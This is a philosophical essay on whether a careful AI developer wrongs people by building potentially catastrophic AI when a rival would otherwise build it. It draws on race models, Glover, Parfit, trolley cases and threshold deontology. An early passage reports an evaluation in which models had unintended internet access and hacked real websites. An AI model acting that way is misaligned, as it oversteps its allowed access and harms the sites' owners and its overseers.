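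Anthropic has also had ordinary failures. Mowshowitz notes that in one of its evaluations, models had unintended access to the open internet 141,006 times and hacked real websites in three incidents. Anthropic deserves credit for reviewing its records and publishing what it found. But it noticed the problem only when trouble at OpenAI prompted that review, which should be uncomfortable for a developer that relies on being more careful than its rivals.

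### Whether a careful firm changes its rivals

Firm A might be only slightly more careful than Firm B and still do a lot of good if its example made Firm B more careful. This is the idea behind Amodei's race to the top, which he defended in October 2026 in an exchange with the policy advocate Nathan Calvin that appears in Mowshowitz (2026), *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. Calvin asked what kind of company Anthropic now was, and listed its chip design team, its deals for $500 billion worth of computing power, its heavy spending on speeding up AI research and its retreat from the promise to pause. Amodei replied that the first three were ordinary business and that the change to the promise was necessary for flexibility. He added that Anthropic had supported SB 53, a California AI safety law, when regulation was very unpopular, and that it had delayed its Mythos model, put strict safeguards against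 biological weapons on its products and refused to sell to companies based in China.

These choices suggest that Anthropic is willing to lose money for safety. But the race to the top works only if other companies follow, and the evidence that they do is mixed. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI all published or updated fuller safety frameworks, but they did so as legal deadlines approached in the United States and Europe. Anthropic can claim some credit for this legal pressure, since Amodei says it played a key role in SB 53 and argued for a stronger version. This may be the best form of the argument, because legislators probably listen more closely to a frontier company, especially one asking to be regulated, than to a company that has left the field.

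Bad practices can spread in the same way. The institute also reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally when they approach certain dangers, some citing competitors. Its reviewers thought this had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". It is hard to know who influenced whom. But if Anthropic takes credit when rivals copy its good practices, it should also accept some responsibility when they abandon one and follow its example or use it as an excuse.

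Since Amodei concedes that leading also speeds up the whole field, it matters how far ahead a careful firm needs to be. After the White House announced voluntary commitments in the fall, Anthropic commented that "you can't do safety from second place". But in November, Amodei added in a footnote that the race to the top still works, though less powerfully, for a company that isn't leading. If that is right, Firm A could stay slightly behind, give up some influence and do less to speed up its rivals. A developer who insists on first place has to show that the extra influence justifies speeding up the field more.

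Critics within the AI safety community make the harsher charge that Anthropic's founders were in effect "moderate accelerationists". Before leaving OpenAI, some of them helped it rapidly scale up its GPT language models. The founders then started a company that soon competed with OpenAI on capabilities. On this view, each step used up so much of the time left for making AI safe that no later safety work could make up for the loss.

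Defenders have two replies. One is that investors would have funded a company like Anthropic anyway and other people would have scaled up the models. This is the replacement claim applied to the past, and it needs the same kind of evidence. The other is that if everyone who worries about AI refuses to build it, the people left building it will be the ones who worry least. The defenders think this effect is bigger than the delay. I find the second reply more plausible, but neither side has measured the two effects, and the critics have not shown that nothing could compensate for the lost time. Still, Amodei's concession means both sides agree that there was some acceleration, so the argument is about its size.

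A firm could also try to influence its rivals by stopping. Williams and Freund thought that a unilateral pause would credibly signal danger, and there is some tension in believing in a race to the top while denying this. If Anthropic can change other companies by telling a few recruits to mention a safety practice, halting its most valuable work would presumably get their attention too. But copying a safety practice may cost a rival little, while matching a pause could cost it billions. A company that stops may also lose the position that gave it influence over others.

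There isn't much evidence either way, because the pauses of summer 2026 lasted only weeks. But the incident that led Anthropic to search its own records suggests that one company's bad news can change what another does. A company that stopped training and explained exactly what had frightened it might also influence rivals and governments. That possibility is a reason for Firm A not to treat Firm B's behavior as fixed when deciding whether to abstain.

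### A model of the race

In 2013, Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman published *Racing to the Precipice*, an early mathematical model of an AI race. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI, and each chooses a level of precaution between 0 and 1, which is also the chance that its system will be safe if it wins. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest skill minus precaution wins. A team's payoff is 1 if it wins safely, 1 − *e* if another team wins safely, and 0 if anyone's system causes a disaster, where *e* stands for enmity. At an enmity of 0, a team doesn't care which team wins safely, and at 1 it considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster.

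Suppose the teams know one another's skill, and the leader has an advantage of *L* over the next team. If the leader chooses precaution *s*, the second team can overtake it by choosing slightly less than *s* − *L*. Overtaking gives the second team an expected payoff of about *s* − *L*, and staying behind gives it *s*(1 − *e*). It will overtake whenever *s* is greater than *L*/*e*, so the leader can stay in front only by keeping its precautions at or below that level. With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 1, the leader takes precautions of only 0.2, and the chance of disaster is 80%. If enmity falls to 0.4, the leader can raise its precautions to 0.5 and still stay in front.

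Close races between hostile teams are therefore the most dangerous. Adding teams can also raise the risk. If no team knows how skilled any team is, and competition is fierce enough for teams to cut corners, doubling the number of teams halves the precaution each one takes. Surprisingly, information makes things worse, because teams that know how close the race is have more reason to gamble.

Firm A's leaders might object that they aren't like these teams, because they don't mind who wins as long as the system is safe. Under the model's rules, this may not help. Suppose Firm A has a lead of 0.1 and no enmity, while Firm B has an enmity of 1. If Firm A takes full precautions, Firm B can overtake it with precautions just under 0.9. Firm A can regain the lead by cutting its own precautions very slightly, which looks like an improvement because Firm A would still be the more careful winner. Firm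 B then cuts again and Firm A follows, each time correctly judging that it would be the safer winner. They stop only when Firm A's precautions have fallen to 0.1 and the chance of disaster is 90%. If Firm A had kept full precautions and let Firm B win, the chance would have been about 10%.

The model assumes that firms cut corners only to win, so a firm without rivals would take every precaution. But Firm A's leaders fear Firm B partly because they think it would be careless even if it were alone. Carelessness also seems to bring less speed in practice than the model assumes. The three companies with the highest safety grades in 2026 were also the three American companies at the frontier, while xAI and DeepSeek, which received failing grades, were behind. Perhaps a lead allows companies to take more care, as the model predicts, or perhaps the same money and talent help with both safety and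 speed.

*The Manhattan Trap* (2025), by Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman, applies related reasoning to states, though it is more an argument about strategy than an extension of the earlier mathematics. A main reason for the United States to race is the belief that superintelligence would give one country a decisive military advantage. If that belief is true, Katzke and Futerman argue, China has a strong reason to attack or sabotage the American effort before it succeeds. Racing also leaves less time to learn how to control the system, and whoever does control it could threaten democracy at home. Anyone who uses the replacement defense about a rival state therefore has to count the dangers that an American race would add, as well as the danger of China winning.

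### The example in numbers

An example with made-up numbers shows what the defense depends on, though nobody can measure such risks precisely. Suppose Firm A's leaders estimate that if they abstain, there is a 90% chance that Firm B builds the system, which would then have a 20% chance of killing everyone. The total risk if Firm A abstains is 0.9 × 20%, or 18%.

If Firm A enters, it has a 60% chance of finishing first, with a system that has a 10% chance of killing everyone. Firm B has a 40% chance of finishing first, and because the race has made it hastier, its system has a 25% chance of killing everyone. The total risk is (0.6 × 10%) + (0.4 × 25%), or 16%. This calculation assumes that only the first system matters, which is more favorable to Firm A than the earlier assumption that both firms' systems endanger everyone.

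On these numbers, Firm A's entry lowers the risk by two percentage points. Without the extra haste, Firm B's risk would have stayed at 20% and the total would have been 14%, so the race halves the benefit. Another drawback of entering is that it eliminates the 10% chance that nobody would build the system if Firm A abstained.

The defense fails on these numbers if the chance of replacement is below 80%, because 0.8 × 20% is 16%, the same as the risk if Firm A enters. The other inputs have break-even points too. Changing one number at a time and leaving the rest alone gives these results:

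| Input | Value in the example | Entering no longer lowers the risk if this |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that Firm B builds if Firm A abstains | 90% | falls to 80% |
| Firm B's risk if Firm A abstains | 20% | falls to about 17.8% |
| Firm B's risk if Firm A enters | 25% | rises to 30% |
| Firm A's chance of finishing first | 60% | falls to about 47% |
| Firm A's own risk | 10% | rises to about 13.3% |

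The defense is most sensitive to the first two inputs. It fails if either falls by about a ninth, whereas Firm A's own risk would have to rise by a third to defeat it. This is awkward for Firm A, since it knows much more about its own precautions than about what Firm B would do in its absence.

The chance that another developer would replace a single American company under present laws is probably well above 80%, because two other companies are already at the frontier. The chance that another country would replace the United States as a whole is harder to estimate and depends on the period. China might be very likely to build the system within 20 years but much less likely to build it within three.

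Firm B's risk is the more doubtful input. The example assumes Firm B is twice as dangerous as Firm A even without a race, but the evidence on the leading American companies doesn't establish a gap nearly that large. Suppose instead that Firm B's risk is 15% if Firm A abstains and 20% if Firm A enters. The total risk is then 13.5% if Firm A abstains and 14% if it enters. Firm A is still the more careful firm and would still very probably be replaced, but it makes the world slightly more dangerous by taking part.

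Firm A's influence on Firm B can change the result in either direction. If Firm A's good example reduced Firm B's risk during the race from 25% to 20%, entering would reduce the total from 18% to 14%. If Firm A instead abstained and publicly explained why, and this reduced Firm B's risk from 20% to 17%, the total would be 15.3%, lower than the 16% in the original example. Firm A's leaders can't fairly count the first kind of influence and ignore the second.

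They also can't rely on a two-point margin when the estimates are their own. Suppose they have been slightly too optimistic about themselves and too pessimistic about everyone else, so that their own risk is really 11%, Firm B's risk in a race is 26%, and the chance of replacement is 85%. The risk would then be 17% whether Firm A enters or abstains.

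## Whether an act stops being wrong because another would have done it

The no-difference claim does not require Firm A to be safer than Firm B, so Firm A's leaders can make it without defending a two-point margin. Suppose Firm B is certain to build the system if Firm A abstains, only one of them will build it, and either firm's system would have a 20% chance of killing everyone. Everyone then faces a 20% chance of death whatever Firm A does, and Firm A's leaders conclude that they wrong nobody by building. These assumptions favor Firm A more than the evidence justifies, so if the claim fails under them, no further discovery about rivals could make it succeed.

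### Glover's weapons scientist

The philosopher Jonathan Glover examined this reasoning in a 1975 essay, *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* (Polish translation, Glover 2003). He describes a scientist who, like George the chemist, could take a job developing chemical and biological weapons. The scientist admits that it would be better if his country did no such research, but he says, correctly, that someone else will do it if he doesn't. People defended British arms sales to South Africa in the same way. Glover points out that this reasoning would also permit working as a hired killer or as a torturer for the secret police, since someone else will always be willing to take the job.

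Glover thinks the argument is very hard to refute, especially for anyone who judges acts mainly by their consequences, even though most people would not take it seriously from a torturer. He first distinguishes it from the claim that one's own contribution is too small to matter. In his example, 100 armed bandits raid a village and each steals one villager's lunch, a plate of 100 beans. Feeling guilty, they return a week later and each takes one bean from every plate. No villager could notice the loss of one bean, so each bandit goes home believing he has harmed nobody, although the villagers are as hungry as before. Glover replies that each bandit is responsible for his fraction of the total harm.

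That reply would work against an engineer who said her own code added very little to the danger, but not against Firm A's leaders. They are more like a bandit who takes a whole lunch and explains that another bandit was about to take it.

Asking "what if everyone did that?" does not help much either. Glover draws on David Lyons, who argued that the question has to include every feature of the act that affects its results. We would therefore have to ask what would happen if scientists accepted weapons jobs whenever an equally qualified person was ready to take the job instead. Just as many weapons would exist as if those scientists had all refused.

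Glover thinks an appeal to side effects is more promising. A scientist who refuses the job can look for more useful work, which the other applicants might not have done. His refusal may slightly lower the standing of weapons research among his colleagues, and he can campaign against it without looking like a hypocrite. If he accepts, he may come to despise himself. Firm A's leaders should consider all of these effects, which cast doubt on whether replacement ever leaves everything else exactly as it was. But Glover concedes that side effects will not always favor refusing. For a scientist with no influence, a large family and no other job offers, they may favor taking the job, and if only consequences count, he should then take it.

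### What the claim assumes about harm

The no-difference claim seems to assume that we wrong people only by harming them, and that we harm them only if they end up worse off than they would otherwise have been. Philosophers call the second assumption the counterfactual comparative account of harm. *Plural harm* (Carlson, Johansson and Risberg, 2023) defines it as the view that an event harms a person if and only if she would have been better off had it not occurred. The account is attractive because it explains, for instance, why death harms someone who would otherwise have gone on living happily.

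The account has a problem with cases of overdetermination, where more than one cause would have been enough to produce the harm. Tomlin (2022), in *The Impure Non-Identity Problem*, imagines five people stabbing Julius Caesar at the same moment, when any one of the wounds would have killed him. Caesar would still have died if any one of the five had not stabbed him, so the account implies that nobody harmed him.

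In cases of preemption, one cause acts first and the other never operates. Suppose an assassin shoots and kills a politician while a second assassin stands ready to fire if the first one doesn't. The politician would have died anyway, so on the counterfactual account the first assassin did not harm him. The second assassin did nothing to him, so the account implies that neither assassin harmed a man who was shot dead. Firm A's case has the same structure, because Firm B stays out only if Firm A builds.

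In another well-known example, which Carlson and colleagues also discuss, Bobby Knight chokes a philosopher in a rage. Knight has been taking anger management classes, and if he had not used what he learned there, he would have torn the man limb from limb. The account implies that the choking did no harm, which is hard to believe. But this example is less useful against Firm A than the assassins example, because Knight could have left the philosopher alone, whereas Firm A cannot make anyone safe by abstaining.

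Some philosophers accept these results. Petersson (2018), in *Over-Determined Harms and Harmless Pluralities*, keeps the view that harming someone means making a difference for the worse, and suggests that there can be other reasons to call an act bad or hold someone responsible for it. Neil Feit has likewise defended the account by giving harm a smaller role in moral theory, although *Feit on the normative importance of harm* (2023) argues that his defense fails. According to LSE's *The real problem with counterfactual accounts of harm* (2026), Adam Wingårdh considers counterfactual accounts dominant and thinks objections based on special cases have limited force, though he criticizes the accounts on other grounds.

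Firm A's leaders could therefore reasonably insist that they harm nobody. But this would clear them only if we wrong people solely by harming them, and the game of Russian roulette played on a sleeping man shows that this is false. The gun did not fire, so the sleeper was unharmed, but the shooter still wronged him. Now suppose a second player was waiting with an identical revolver and would have taken a turn if the first had declined. The sleeper's chance of dying was then one in six whether or not the first player took his turn. The first player's act was outrageous when he was alone, and it is very hard to believe that the second player's presence would make it innocent.

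### Parfit's repair

In *Reasons and Persons*, Derek Parfit (1984) tried to explain what the two shooters do wrong without giving up the counterfactual account. He argues that an act that harms nobody by itself can still be wrong if it belongs to a group of acts that together harm people. If X and Y shoot someone at the same moment, neither makes the victim worse off, but he would have lived if both had acted differently. They therefore harm him together, and each acts wrongly. Parfit excludes bystanders by counting only the smallest group whose members would have spared the victim if they had all acted differently. The victim would also have lived if X, Y and Fred Astaire had all acted differently, but that does not make Astaire one of the killers.

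The second assassin on the roof, who never fires, is harder for Parfit to deal with. The only shot is the first assassin's, and the politician would have died without it, so no set of shots made him worse off. The problem is worse in a case from Carlson and colleagues, where one gunman kills the victim and another, who would otherwise have killed him, then fires into the corpse. On accounts like Parfit's, the two shots together harm the victim, because he would have lived if neither man had fired. But if the second gunman had seen that the victim was dead and not fired, there would have been no such pair of shots. Whether the first gunman did wrong would then depend on whether the second fired after the victim was already dead.

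Someone could save the repair by counting the second assassin's earlier acts, such as loading his rifle and climbing to the roof. If the first assassin had not fired and the second had stayed at home, the politician would have lived. Similarly, Firm A's building and Firm B's preparations could together endanger people, since Firm B must already have hired researchers and bought chips if it is ready to step in. This works for rivals that have already acted, but not for a company that investors would found only if Firm A left the market. It is also strange for whether Firm A wrongs people to depend on whether its replacement has already rented an office.

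Feit, who developed Parfit's suggestion into a general account, faces a similar difficulty in the Bobby Knight case, because the dismemberment never happened. He adds Knight's rage to the set. But if Knight would not have attacked anyone without the rage, the rage alone is the smallest set, and the choking is no longer part of the explanation.

Petersson has a more basic objection, which he illustrates with a paper that two reviewers both reject when one rejection would have been enough. The author would have been better off if neither had rejected it. But if they had not both rejected it, one of them still would have, and the paper would still have failed. So the pair of rejections makes no more difference than either rejection alone. In Petersson's view, someone who thinks harm requires making a difference for the worse should therefore not say that the two rejections together harm the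 author.

Parfit himself gave up the repair in a rough draft, *What We Together Do* (1988), where he wrote that "the mistake was mine" and that we never need to appeal to what people do together. He distinguished what is wrong given all the facts from what is wrong given what a person has reason to believe. The second sense is the one that matters for blame. Given all the facts, the two shooters act wrongly together, though neither does individually. If neither knew about the other, each was attempting murder, and Parfit thought it would be fair to punish both as murderers. If each was certain that the other would shoot, and they had not agreed to it beforehand, he thought that blame might depend on their motives.

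Parfit later argues that if holding back can't make things worse, and there is the slightest chance that enough others will hold back too, even a consequentialist ought to hold back. If Firm B's chance of building were 99% instead of 100%, Firm A could reduce the risk of extinction from 20% to 19.8% by abstaining. With about eight billion people alive, that would save an expected 16 million lives. So, leaving aside the benefits of AI, consequentialists can accept the no-difference claim only if the replacement is certain, and no real developer has that certainty about a rival.

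### One agent's act and another's readiness

Deontologists can explain what is wrong with the first assassin's shot without settling any of this, because they can start from what he did. In Firm A's case, the relevant constraint forbids exposing people to a serious chance of death without their agreement. Whether Firm A has violated it depends on what the firm did, how dangerous that was and whether those people agreed, not on what Firm B plans to do.

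Given Firm B's plans, people could have expected to face the same 20% risk from Firm B if Firm A had abstained. Firm B would then have crossed a constraint of its own and given them a complaint against it. That would have been a different wrong because a different agent would have committed it. But Firm B has not built the system, so it has not committed that wrong. Firm A's leaders are therefore trying to show that their firm's act was not wrong by citing a wrong that nobody has committed.

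The non-identity of agents means that the developer and its would-be replacement are two agents, and each has to answer for its own acts. Firm B's readiness to take Firm A's place changes people's prospects, but it does not turn Firm A's act into Firm B's or make it a different kind of act. This idea is unrelated to Parfit's "non-identity problem", which concerns people who would never have existed if we had acted differently.

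The no-difference claim may seem more plausible than it is because similar reasoning works well for duties to help. Parfit imagines someone who can save either J's life or K's arm and knows that someone else will certainly save J if she doesn't. She should save K's arm. "Someone else will do it" is a good reason to leave the rescue to others, because what matters is that J survives, whoever saves him. But a constraint against endangering people is not a duty to bring about a result that others can bring about instead. If it were, the surgeon in Transplant could kill his patient to stop two other surgeons from killing theirs.

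Glover distrusts this emphasis on one's own part in events, which he calls the Solzhenitsyn principle. The name comes from a passage in Solzhenitsyn's Nobel lecture about letting the lie come into the world, and even rule it, but not with one's own help. Glover suspects that people who follow the principle avoid doing wrong themselves while others suffer the consequences. He compares them to the old woman in *The Brothers Karamazov* whose guardian angel is pulling her out of a lake of fire by an onion she once gave to a beggar. When other sinners cling to her, she kicks them away, shouting that the onion is hers, and it breaks.

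This could be a serious charge against a developer who abstained knowing that more people would die as a result. It doesn't apply to Firm A, because on the present assumptions the risk is 20% whether or not it abstains.

Glover also discusses Williams's case of Jim, a traveler who comes upon soldiers about to shoot twenty Indians. If Jim agrees to shoot one of them, the rest will go free. Glover notes that, if we ignore the numbers, the principle makes it worse for Jim to shoot a man than to refuse when he knows that a soldier will shoot the same man. He finds this questionable because it relies on a moral difference between harmful acts and equally harmful omissions. But if we ignore the numbers, Jim would be shooting a man without saving anyone, simply because the man was about to die. Few people would think that was as innocent as refusing. Anyone who sees no moral difference between the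 two will also have trouble accepting the ban on killing in Transplant, and will have rejected deontology before considering Firm A.

### Whose complaint is it?

A better objection starts from the people whom constraints are supposed to protect. Suppose we ask someone at risk, the day before the launch, whether she wants Firm A to abstain. On the present assumptions she has no reason to say yes, because Firm B would put her in the same danger. It is then hard to see what complaint she has if Firm A violates the constraint. The constraint begins to seem like a protection for the consciences of Firm A's leaders, which is roughly what Glover suspected.

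But a person can complain about how someone treated her as well as about how things turned out. The sleeper in the roulette game has a complaint against the player who pulled the trigger, even though the gun did not fire and a second player was waiting. The woman has no reason to prefer one firm to the other, but she has an excellent reason to want neither of them to do it, so her indifference between them is not consent. She can demand that each firm refrain, and Firm A does not answer that demand by telling her that Firm B would ignore it too.

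The objection is still partly right. Parfit describes a case in which X has tricked someone into drinking a poison that will soon kill him painfully. Y can save a third person's life, but only by doing something that will also kill the poisoned man immediately and painlessly. Parfit thinks Y should do it, because the poisoned man loses nothing that matters and the other person gains a life. Many deontologists would want to know more about how Y causes the death, but the conclusion is plausible. If it is correct, a constraint may be easier to override when the victim would have suffered as much anyway. But Y is saving a life, and Firm A has no comparable reason to build the system if both firms are equally dangerous. Building it may be easier to justify because someone else would have built it, but Firm A still needs another reason to do so.

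### Murder, surgery and several laboratories

People who worry about AI have had this argument about the existing companies. Critics say that building a machine that may kill everyone is wrong, much as murder is, and that it doesn't become acceptable because others are doing it. Defenders answer that a murderer's victim would otherwise have lived, whereas if one laboratory stops, another may kill everyone anyway. Critics reply that if several people are plotting to kill Bob, it is still wrong to kill him yourself, even by a method slightly less likely to work.

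The critics are right about the no-difference claim. Building AI doesn't differ from murder just because several laboratories could do it, since a murder victim can also have several would-be murderers. The comparison is unfair for another reason: a murderer wants his victim dead, while Firm A's leaders don't want anyone to die. Russian roulette with a second player waiting is a closer match, but the second player doesn't make that game acceptable either.

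The defenders' other comparisons are more persuasive. A surgeon may perform a dangerous operation on a patient with a deadly illness because it adds a new risk but lowers the patient's overall chance of dying. A country may keep nuclear weapons because its enemies have them. If two political parties both want genocide, a decent person might start a third to compete for their voters. Critics point out a serious difference, which is that the surgeon needs the patient's consent, while nobody has asked the people whom AI endangers.

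These comparisons also don't support the no-difference claim, because in each of them the person takes part to make things better. The surgeon would have no defense if the operation were as likely to kill the patient as the illness. The same defenders concede that a lone developer would be reckless to continue, since it could eliminate the risk by stopping. They care about the other laboratories because a careful company might reduce a danger that it can't eliminate, which is a lesser-evil justification.

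### What the people at risk can still claim

If Firm A would wrong people by building the system in a world without Firm B, it also wrongs them by building it in a world with Firm B, unless something else justifies it. But Firm B's presence weakens their complaint. If Firm A were the only developer, people could complain that it exposed them to a 20% chance of death and that they would have been safe without it. With Firm B ready to build the system, they can make only the first complaint. Firm A's act is therefore less serious than a lone developer's, though there is no formula for how much less.

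The remaining complaint depends on the full 20%, no matter how many rivals are waiting. Anthropic's marginal risk analysis compares its systems' risks with those that other developers pose anyway. It can therefore show at most that people would not have been safe without Anthropic, not that they have nothing to complain about.

Compensation is harder to settle. Nobody would be left to receive it after an extinction, so suppose Firm A's system cripples a thousand people and Firm B's would have crippled the same thousand. Kamm (2003), in *Baselines and Compensation*, asks how to assign liability for an injury that the victim would have suffered anyway. On what she calls the causal approach, we compare the injured people with how they were before the injury, and Firm A owes them for all of it. On the counterfactual approach, we compare them with how they would have been without Firm A's act,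 and Firm A appears to owe them nothing.

Teng argues in *Loss Counterfactuals* that private law should normally measure a loss by what would have happened without the wrong, but should make exceptions where there is a good moral reason. There is one here, because the thousand people can't claim anything from Firm B, which did nothing to them, so if Firm B's readiness also protects Firm A, they get nothing from anyone.

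The counterfactual approach may not even favor Firm A. If Firm B had crippled these people, they would have been just as badly injured, but they would have had a claim against Firm B. Because Firm A injured them instead, they don't have that claim. Unless Firm A pays them what Firm B would have owed, they are worse off than if Firm A had abstained.

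## Whether the risk can be justified as the lesser evil

Firm A's leaders can admit that people have a complaint against them and still argue that building the system is the lesser evil. This argument only works if Firm B is the more dangerous developer, as in the earlier example, where everyone faces an 18% chance of death if Firm A abstains and a 16% chance if it enters.

### Turning the trolley

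Philosophers usually explain this kind of justification with a runaway trolley. *Lesser-Evil Justifications* (Gordon-Solmon and Pummer, 2022) gives the standard version, in which the trolley is about to kill five people and a pedestrian can flip a switch to send it down a sidetrack, where it will kill a trapped workman. Most deontologists think the pedestrian may flip the switch, even though this infringes the workman's right to life. But most also think he may not save the five by pushing the workman in front of the trolley, although the same number of people would die.

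The usual explanation is that the second act uses the workman as a means, because his body stops the trolley. If the pedestrian flips the switch instead, the workman's death is a side effect, and the five would be just as safe if he escaped. Many people judge war similarly. Lazar (2017) sets out the principles that soldiers may never kill noncombatants intentionally, and may kill them unintentionally only if the harm is proportionate to the goals of the attack.

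Kamm (2024) treats the trolley case as part of a wider problem for anyone who accepts a constraint on harming people who threaten nobody. She asks whether someone may redirect a flood or an unmanned missile from a large city toward a small country town, even if they may not kill people in some other way to stop it. If so, whether causing harm is permissible depends on how the harm comes about as well as on how many people it affects. *Trolley Problem and Aggression* discusses a similar proposal by Pincione, which allows a bystander to turn the trolley if, judged beforehand, doing so gives everyone under threat a better chance of survival, and if the lesser harm comes about in the right way, for example as an effect of the greater good itself.

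Firm A doesn't use the people it endangers as a means, since its system would keep Firm B out of the market whether or not it killed anyone. But unlike the pedestrian who turns the trolley, redirecting an existing threat, Firm A creates a new threat to keep Firm B from creating another. Firm A is more like someone who tries to stop a missile headed for a city by firing a second one that might itself destroy the city. That may sometimes be permissible, but it doesn't follow from the permission to turn a trolley.

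### Permission or duty

People who accept that the pedestrian may turn the trolley usually add that he doesn't have to. Frowe disagrees in *Lesser-Evil Justifications for Harming*. She regards these cases as rescues, and thinks we must ordinarily rescue people unless doing so would require too great a sacrifice from us or violate someone's rights. If saving the five justifies infringing the workman's right, then turning the trolley doesn't violate that right, and since it also requires little sacrifice from the pedestrian, he must do it.

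Judith Jarvis Thomson came to think that turning the trolley does violate the workman's rights. Alec Walen and David Wasserman object that becoming a killer is itself too much to ask of the pedestrian. In *Must we turn the trolley?* (2023), Lillehammer also defends the common view that turning it is optional.

If Frowe is right and building really is the lesser evil, it would ordinarily be wrong for Firm A's leaders not to build, so they can't treat building as merely optional. They could hardly object that it is too great a sacrifice, since they expect to make money from it. They can check their own sincerity by asking whether they would still think they had to build if it was going to ruin them.

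Gordon-Solmon and Pummer defend the common view by distinguishing exact balance from rough balance. Someone choosing between two nearly identical law firms should take the one that offers slightly more pay. But someone torn between careers in law and philosophy may remain torn after the law firm raises its offer, because the careers are good in different ways. Gordon-Solmon and Pummer think the reasons to save lives and the reasons not to infringe a right are like the two careers. If the pedestrian may either turn the trolley or leave it, adding a sixth person to the main track needn't make turning it obligatory.

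They illustrate this with numbers. Turning the trolley onto the workman is impermissible if it saves one person, optional if it saves between three and 18, and a duty if it saves 100. Pushing him in front of the trolley uses him as a means, so it might be permissible only if it saves 100. Nobody can defend these exact figures, but they show how much such a view differs from simply counting deaths.

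### Why a small gain isn't enough

If killing were justified whenever it saved slightly more people than it killed, the right to life would hardly restrict anyone who wanted to maximize the number of lives saved. *People in Suitcases* (Kowalczyk, 2022) discusses a further reason for constraints, from Robert Nozick. Each of us has a separate life, and a person who is sacrificed for others "does not get some overbalancing good from his sacrifice". In the trolley case, the survival of the five does nothing for the workman who dies. A deontologist can allow the pedestrian to turn the trolley and still think that it takes much more than one life saved to justify killing someone.

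Firm A's two-point gain combines a larger benefit with a nearly equal harm:

| Source of the risk that everyone dies | Firm A abstains | Firm A enters |
|---|---|---|
| Firm A's system | 0 points | 6 points |
| Firm B's system, without extra haste | 18 points | 8 points |
| Firm B's extra haste because of the race | 0 points | 2 points |
| Total | 18% | 16% |

If Firm A enters, Firm B's chance of finishing first falls from the 90% it would have unopposed to 40%, which removes ten points of risk. But Firm A adds six points with its own system and two more by making Firm B rush. It prevents ten points of risk by imposing eight, a ratio of 1.25 to 1.

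This is like turning a trolley away from five people and toward four, which few deontologists would allow. A pedestrian who must save three people for every one he kills would need 12 people on the main track to justify killing four on the sidetrack. With the other numbers unchanged, Firm A would reach that ratio only if its system's chance of killing everyone fell from 10% to about 2.2%. To match the five-to-one ratio in the original trolley case, its system would have to be perfectly safe, because Firm B's extra haste alone accounts for two percentage points of risk.

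Firm A's leaders might reply that Firm B is responsible for its own haste. How much that matters depends on how we treat the wrongdoing of others, but the argument fails either way. If we count the haste as a reduction in the benefit, Firm A prevents eight points of risk by imposing six, a ratio of about 1.33. Even if we ignored the haste, the ratio would be below 1.7.

### Do the stakes override the constraint?

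Threshold deontologists might object that ratios don't matter when everyone could die, because if anything is bad enough to override a constraint, human extinction is. Reducing the risk of extinction by two percentage points saves an expected 160 million lives.

Whether this helps Firm A depends on the kind of threshold. In their Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, Alexander and Moore distinguish a fixed threshold, which is the same for every constraint, from a sliding one, which rises with the gravity of the wrong. On a sliding threshold, less has to be at stake to justify stepping on a snail than stepping on a baby. The size of the catastrophe would then support Firm A's case but also raise the threshold it has to meet, since exposing everyone alive to eight percentage points of extinction risk must be among the gravest wrongs of its kind.

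A fixed threshold is more favorable to Firm A, but Alexander and Moore point out that it is unclear how we should reason once we have crossed it. If we should then minimize deaths, Firm A should build. If we should still give extra weight to the harm we do ourselves, Firm A should abstain once each of the eight points it causes counts for more than 1.25 times as much as each of the ten it prevents.

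Alexander has long argued that any such threshold is arbitrary. If we may torture an innocent person to save 1,000 people, why not to save 900, and why not require 2,000? A threshold also seems to have strange results. Suppose the number of people in danger is one short of the threshold for killing an innocent person to save them. It might then be permissible to put one more person in danger and then kill the innocent person to save them all.

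Firm A could exploit a threshold in much the same way. If the danger from Firm B fell just short of justifying building, Firm A could publish its methods, let Firm B catch up, and then cite the increased danger as its justification. A threshold for AI developers would therefore have to exclude danger that the developer helped create. That is a serious restriction, since the leading companies are partly responsible for how close their competitors are behind them.

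Cook, who wrote a thesis defending moderate deontology, thinks we can find thresholds that aren't arbitrary by appealing democratically to commonsense moral intuitions. This would probably produce a range rather than a precise number, but a range may be all we need. Even without knowing exactly how many people must be on the main track to justify killing four, we can doubt that five is enough.

The charge that any threshold is arbitrary also doesn't give Firm A's leaders a justification that a deontologist could accept. If no threshold is defensible, we can either keep constraints that never give way, in which case Firm A may not build, or give up constraints altogether. Firm A's leaders can choose the second option, but they would then be consequentialists.

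### Risking and killing

So far we have judged risking people's lives by the same ratio as killing them. But the pedestrian is certain to kill the workman, while Firm A will probably kill nobody.

Lazar (2017), in *Risky Killing*, gives a reason to treat the two differently. He imagines Allie, who is demolishing a building to clear the site for development. In one version the building seems empty, and there is a 1% chance that someone is inside. In the other she hears a voice that might be a television, and the chance is 80%. In both versions she goes ahead and kills a man named Bruce. Most philosophers would say that she is more to blame in the second version but that the killing is equally wrong in both. Lazar thinks the second killing is also a graver wrong, because it shows more disrespect for Bruce and makes his safety depend more on luck.

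If so, imposing an 8% risk of death should count for less than 8% of a certain killing. Lazar offers a scale, which he admits is artificial, on which the wrong of killing an innocent person rises from 50 to 100 as the killer becomes more certain of the person's innocence. If we apply the scale to Firm A's uncertainty about whether it will kill anyone at all, killing someone after taking an 8% chance of doing so would score 54 instead of 100. The risk would then have about 54% of the weight that a simple proportion would give it. The benefit isn't discounted this way, because preventing a death avoids the same loss whatever the odds. A required ratio of three to one would therefore fall to about 1.6 to one.

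Firm A would still fail at 1.25. But if saving two lives were enough to justify one certain killing, the required ratio would fall to about 1.1, and Firm A would pass. The difference between risking and killing therefore makes it uncertain whether Firm A is justified. There is also little reason to be lenient about a 10% chance of killing everyone, which is ten times the chance that Allie takes when the building seems empty.

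### The same people either way

Firm A's leaders have a much better reply, which is that nobody in their case is in the position of the workman on the sidetrack. He was safe until the pedestrian endangered him, and he dies so that other people can live. Firm A endangers the same people it protects from Firm B, and it lowers each person's chance of death from 18% to 16%.

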